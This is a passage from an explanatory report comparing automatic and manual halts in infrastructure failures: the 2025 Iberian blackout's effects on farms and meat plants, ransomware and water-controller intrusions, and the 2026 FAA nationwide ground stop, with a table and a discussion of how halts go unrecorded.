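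The investigation does not show that people would have done better. In Spain, staff had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which are large coils that pull the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. ENTSO-E recommends better settings for automatic disconnection and defence plans that can respond to fast changes in voltage. Neither recommendation would put a person in charge of each trip. The panel found several causes, so its findings don't establish that correct settings alone would have prevented the blackout.

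Recovery took far longer than the collapse. Power Peak Digest reports that operators had restored the Portuguese grid by 00:22 and the Spanish grid by 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. Their first attempts at a black start (starting a power station without outside power) failed.

### Farms and food plants in the same blackout

Irrigation on many Valencian farms recovered more slowly than the grid. FreshFruitPortal's *Blackout in Spain impacts Valencian agriculture* cites the local farmers' association, which reported that the power cut had reset or disrupted irrigation programs, so many growers still could not water on the morning of 29 April. The weekend had been hot, and some crops were at a sensitive stage. Controllers that stored their timetables in permanent memory and resumed them automatically would have avoided this second missed watering.

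The blackout stopped ventilation and automatic feeding on poultry, pig and rabbit farms, and people did the work by hand. Greenhouses and nurseries without generators had trouble with ventilation. Some farmers could not refuel their machinery because filling stations had closed, so even fuel-powered equipment was at risk of stopping. Exporters of fruit and vegetables fared better because most field work continued and many companies had generators for their cold stores.

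Portugal's meat plants were less well prepared. Agroportal reports that, according to their trade association, APIC, most had no generator and could not rent one powerful enough. Slaughter lines stopped with carcasses on them, and the plants had to reject many of these and schedule extra slaughter days to catch up. Tankers could not unload at dairies, which disrupted collection from farms, according to a separate Agroportal report.

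| Sector | Estimated loss | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish meat industry | Up to €190 million | The industry, reported by Insurance Journal (2025) |
| Spanish supermarkets | At least €53 million | Trade association, reported by The Olive Press' *Experts in Spain call for ‘crisis plan’* (2025) |
| Portuguese meat industry | About €7 million | APIC |
| Portuguese dairy industry | Over €3 million | The industry's preliminary figure |

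These are quick estimates by organisations that could benefit from high figures. In its statement, APIC also asks the government to help pay for generators. It estimates a loss of €50,000 to €100,000 at each of 58 large companies and €10,000 to €20,000 at each of 63 smaller ones. The total is between €3.5 million and €7.1 million, so the published figure of €7 million is near the top of that range.

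The Spanish meat estimate is about 27 times the Portuguese one, although Spain was using only a little over four times as much electricity when the grid failed. Spain may have far more meat plants relative to its electricity demand, but the two industries probably also counted different things. FreshFruitPortal's account doesn't give the number of animals that died, so the blackout can't confirm how long animals can survive in a barn without fans. The blackout happened in April, and one on a July afternoon could have been much worse for poultry.

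### Meat plants that stopped with everything in place

JBS was the meat company hit by the 2021 ransomware attack that GAO describes. According to a SciTechDaily article on digital control of the food supply, its plants stopped even though the animals, workers and buildings were all there. The plants lacked the information that the company's computers normally provided. Some Australian farmers overrode the systems, but problems were widespread.

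Later attacks on grocery and food distribution companies disrupted several large US supermarket chains. Online ordering failed and deliveries ran late, even though the goods were still available. SciTechDaily explains that software now has to verify a shipment before anyone can release, insure or sell it. If the software is down, shops may not be able to get food even when warehouses are full.

The article blames the loss of manual procedures. Companies have dropped paper systems to save money, and they no longer train staff for overrides they never expect to use. The article suggests that manual intervention becomes necessary after about 72 hours, but that figure is part of an imagined stress test, and SciTechDaily cites no measurements for it. The article also doesn't report how much production JBS lost or how long each plant took to restart, and it doesn't separate plants disabled by malware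 from those that managers closed as a precaution. That distinction matters for the question of authority because a manager can reverse a precautionary closure but has no such choice when malware has locked the computers.

In February 2020, a company shut down a gas pipeline for about two days because its staff could no longer see what was happening. Hammer, in a newsletter that summarises official reports, describes how ransomware spread from the company's office network and locked the screens its operators watched. The ransomware never affected the controllers that ran the pipeline, and the company never lost control of them.

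A shutdown can be reasonable in that situation, since nobody can supervise a pipeline without monitoring data. But if ransomware locked the screens at a poultry company's head office while the barn fans were still running, switching off the fans would kill the birds. Someone should instead go to each barn and read the thermometer.

Attackers can also order a stop directly. In 2015 and 2016, Russian operators opened circuit breakers on Ukraine's grid by remote command, and about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A farm controller that checks only a command's format would be open to the same attack.

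### A pump station that people ran by hand

In November 2023, a screen at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked." The station serves two townships. Its controller was connected to the internet and still had the factory password. Hammer reports that the operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

The operators at Aliquippa disconnected the damaged controller and kept the water flowing, because the pumps did not depend on it and someone knew how to run them. The decision to disconnect was easy because it did not stop the water supply. Many arguments about who may switch off an automated system treat the system and the process it controls as one thing, even though the two can be separate, as they were here.

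The intrusion was part of a wider campaign. US agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. The controllers shared a factory password, so the same attack could work on all of them. Running one small station by hand does not show that a region could run dozens that way. If each station needed one person on site around the clock, in three shifts, 34 stations would need about 100 people, before allowing for days off.

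Letting a system keep running can also cause harm. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. An independent float switch that closed the inlet when the tank was full would have been a useful automatic stop, and it would have needed no network or password.

### A flight ban that let aircraft land

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned departures nationwide. A contractor had been replacing an old copper line with fibre at a remote radio site in Arkansas. A router there began flooding other routers with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to Hindustan Times' *Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explains what caused FAA nationwide ground stop*. Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop*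 (2026) adds that the FAA was also examining a radar site in Texas.

Transportation Secretary Duffy said in CBS News' *Ground stop proves "we have to get off old network"* that crews normally do such work overnight at large sites, but may do it by day at remote ones because the risk had always been very low. Two days after the failure, he still could not say whether the installation or the router had caused it.

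People ordered the stop. Pratidin Time reports that controllers were receiving inconsistent radar data and had unreliable contact with aircraft, though they had not lost either completely. The officials had no evidence of an imminent collision, but they had a strong reason for a precautionary stop because there was evidence that their instruments might not show one.

After a communications outage, the FAA held departing flights across the US and left inbound international flights to case-by-case decisions, according to the order quoted in The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all of them landed safely, according to CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop*. The FAA let them finish their flights because an aircraft cannot stop safely in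 mid-air. It also exempted medical evacuations, shipments of life-saving medicine and police flights from the stop.

A food plant could use the same approach. Given enough warning, a slaughterhouse could stop unloading animals from the lorries and finish processing those already on the line. The Portuguese plants could not do this because the power failed without warning. A backup supply that could run the line for its last half hour would be cheaper than one that kept the whole plant going.

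The ban may have been wider than necessary. The homeland security secretary said that two areas of the country could still communicate normally (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*), so flights within those areas might have continued. But officials would have had to be sure, within minutes, that the fault would not spread there, when it had already spread from one remote site to much of the country.

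The FAA lifted the ban after four to five hours, but airlines needed about two days to recover. The flight tracker FlightAware counted 9,159 cancelled flights on Friday and more than 6,600 on Saturday, or 16 percent of Saturday's schedule. On Sunday, airlines cancelled about 5.2 percent of flights, compared with a usual 3.4 percent. Another tracker, Flightradar24, counted about 4,700 cancellations for Friday, so the total depends on the tracker and the time of the count.

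Airlines took a long time to recover because each aircraft flies on to other cities, so one missed flight leaves a gap at each later stop, according to an aviation consultant quoted in The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026). Ground crews' reliance on radios and paper also slowed the recovery, according to Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*. Paper may therefore suit a small operation but be a poor way to reschedule thousands of flights at once. A water company might have the same problem if it had to rearrange irrigation for 400 farms by telephone.

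The ground stop caused cancellations, but it may also have prevented a collision. Nobody can know whether it did, because we can't observe what would have happened if flights had kept taking off. No AI system appears to have played a part; the FAA's administrator said there was no evidence of any AI-related issue (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*).

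### Need, fallback and restart compared

| Case | Was the halt needed? | Was there a manual fallback? | Did one cause affect many sites? | Did recovery outlast the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm, 2024 | For some machines, to avoid crooked rows | Yes, row markers or hand steering on many farms | Yes | Hardly for the machines, but late planting remained late |
| San Francisco, 2025 | A brief pause was, a long wait in traffic was not | Yes, but people had to reach each car | Yes | Unclear, since Waymo withdrew the cars during the outage |
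| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | At least ten generator trips broke the rules | On some farms, but not at most Portuguese meat plants | Yes | Yes, 12 to 16 hours after a collapse that took seconds |
| JBS, 2021 | Unclear | Partly | Yes | SciTechDaily gives no times |
| Gas pipeline, 2020 | Debatable, since the controllers still worked | US rules require one, but the company chose to stop | No, one company | Unclear, though the shutdown lasted about two days |
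| Aliquippa, 2023 | Only the controller had to stop | Yes | Yes, a shared factory password | The water kept flowing |
| US flight ban, 2026 | Probably, though perhaps not everywhere | Yes, for landing the aircraft in flight | Yes | Yes, about two days after a ban of under five hours |

The fallbacks that worked did not depend on whatever had failed. A row marker works without satellites, and the pumps at Aliquippa could run without the hacked controller. The weaker fallbacks were vulnerable to the same cause of failure as the main system or relied on the same resource. Waymo's hotline became overloaded at the same time as its remote assistants, and Portuguese meat plants tried to rent large generators when the whole country had lost power. An owner can check for this fairly easily by asking what else would be out of service when the fallback is needed.

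Knowing how long a shock will last can help as much as having a fallback. During the Iberian blackout, a manufacturer in northern Spain sent its workers home after an hour because its head of IT, who had supervised power grid maintenance in Venezuela, expected at least eight hours without electricity. Waymo had only an optimistic forecast from the power company. A poultry farmer with six hours of fuel faces the same uncertainty and should look for more as soon as the outage starts instead of trusting the first repair estimate.

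Because recovery can take so long, owners should include all of it in the loss from a false alarm when they decide whether to halt before asking, and measure it in a drill if they can. Airlines that counted only the hours of the ban would have expected to lose one evening's flights, but they also cancelled about a sixth of the next day's. In the earlier example of the burst main, including the wait for a technician to reopen the valve reversed the decision.

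These comparisons are rough because the cases differ in almost every other way. Judging whether a halt was needed is also much easier in hindsight than it was for the people who had to decide.

### Halts that leave no record

Harmful halts are much easier to find than useful ones. People film a taxi that stalls in front of a fire engine, but a pasteuriser that sends a few hundred litres of cool milk back for reheating attracts no attention. Some of the generators that disconnected in the Iberian blackout may have avoided serious damage by doing so, but nobody publishes records of avoided damage.

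Selective news coverage can greatly distort a reader's impression of how often halts do harm. Suppose controllers make 1,000 halts in a year, of which 990 prevent harm and 10 cause it. If newspapers report five of the harmful halts and one of the useful ones, a reader will conclude that five in six halts do harm, when the true share is one in a hundred.

Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about halts that went badly. A judge reprimanded Waymo for at first refusing to disclose its number of stoppages, which it claimed was a trade secret. A farm that loses a few hundred birds to a software fault may tell only its insurer. The cases here therefore can't show how often automatic halts do more harm than good.

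Suppliers could collect better evidence at little expense. For every halt, a controller can record the reading that triggered it, how long the halt lasted and how long the restart took. Someone then has to add whether the danger was real, because software often cannot determine this by itself. With a few years of these records from 400 farms, a water authority could calculate how often its controllers had halted for a real danger and put that figure into its rules for the next shock.
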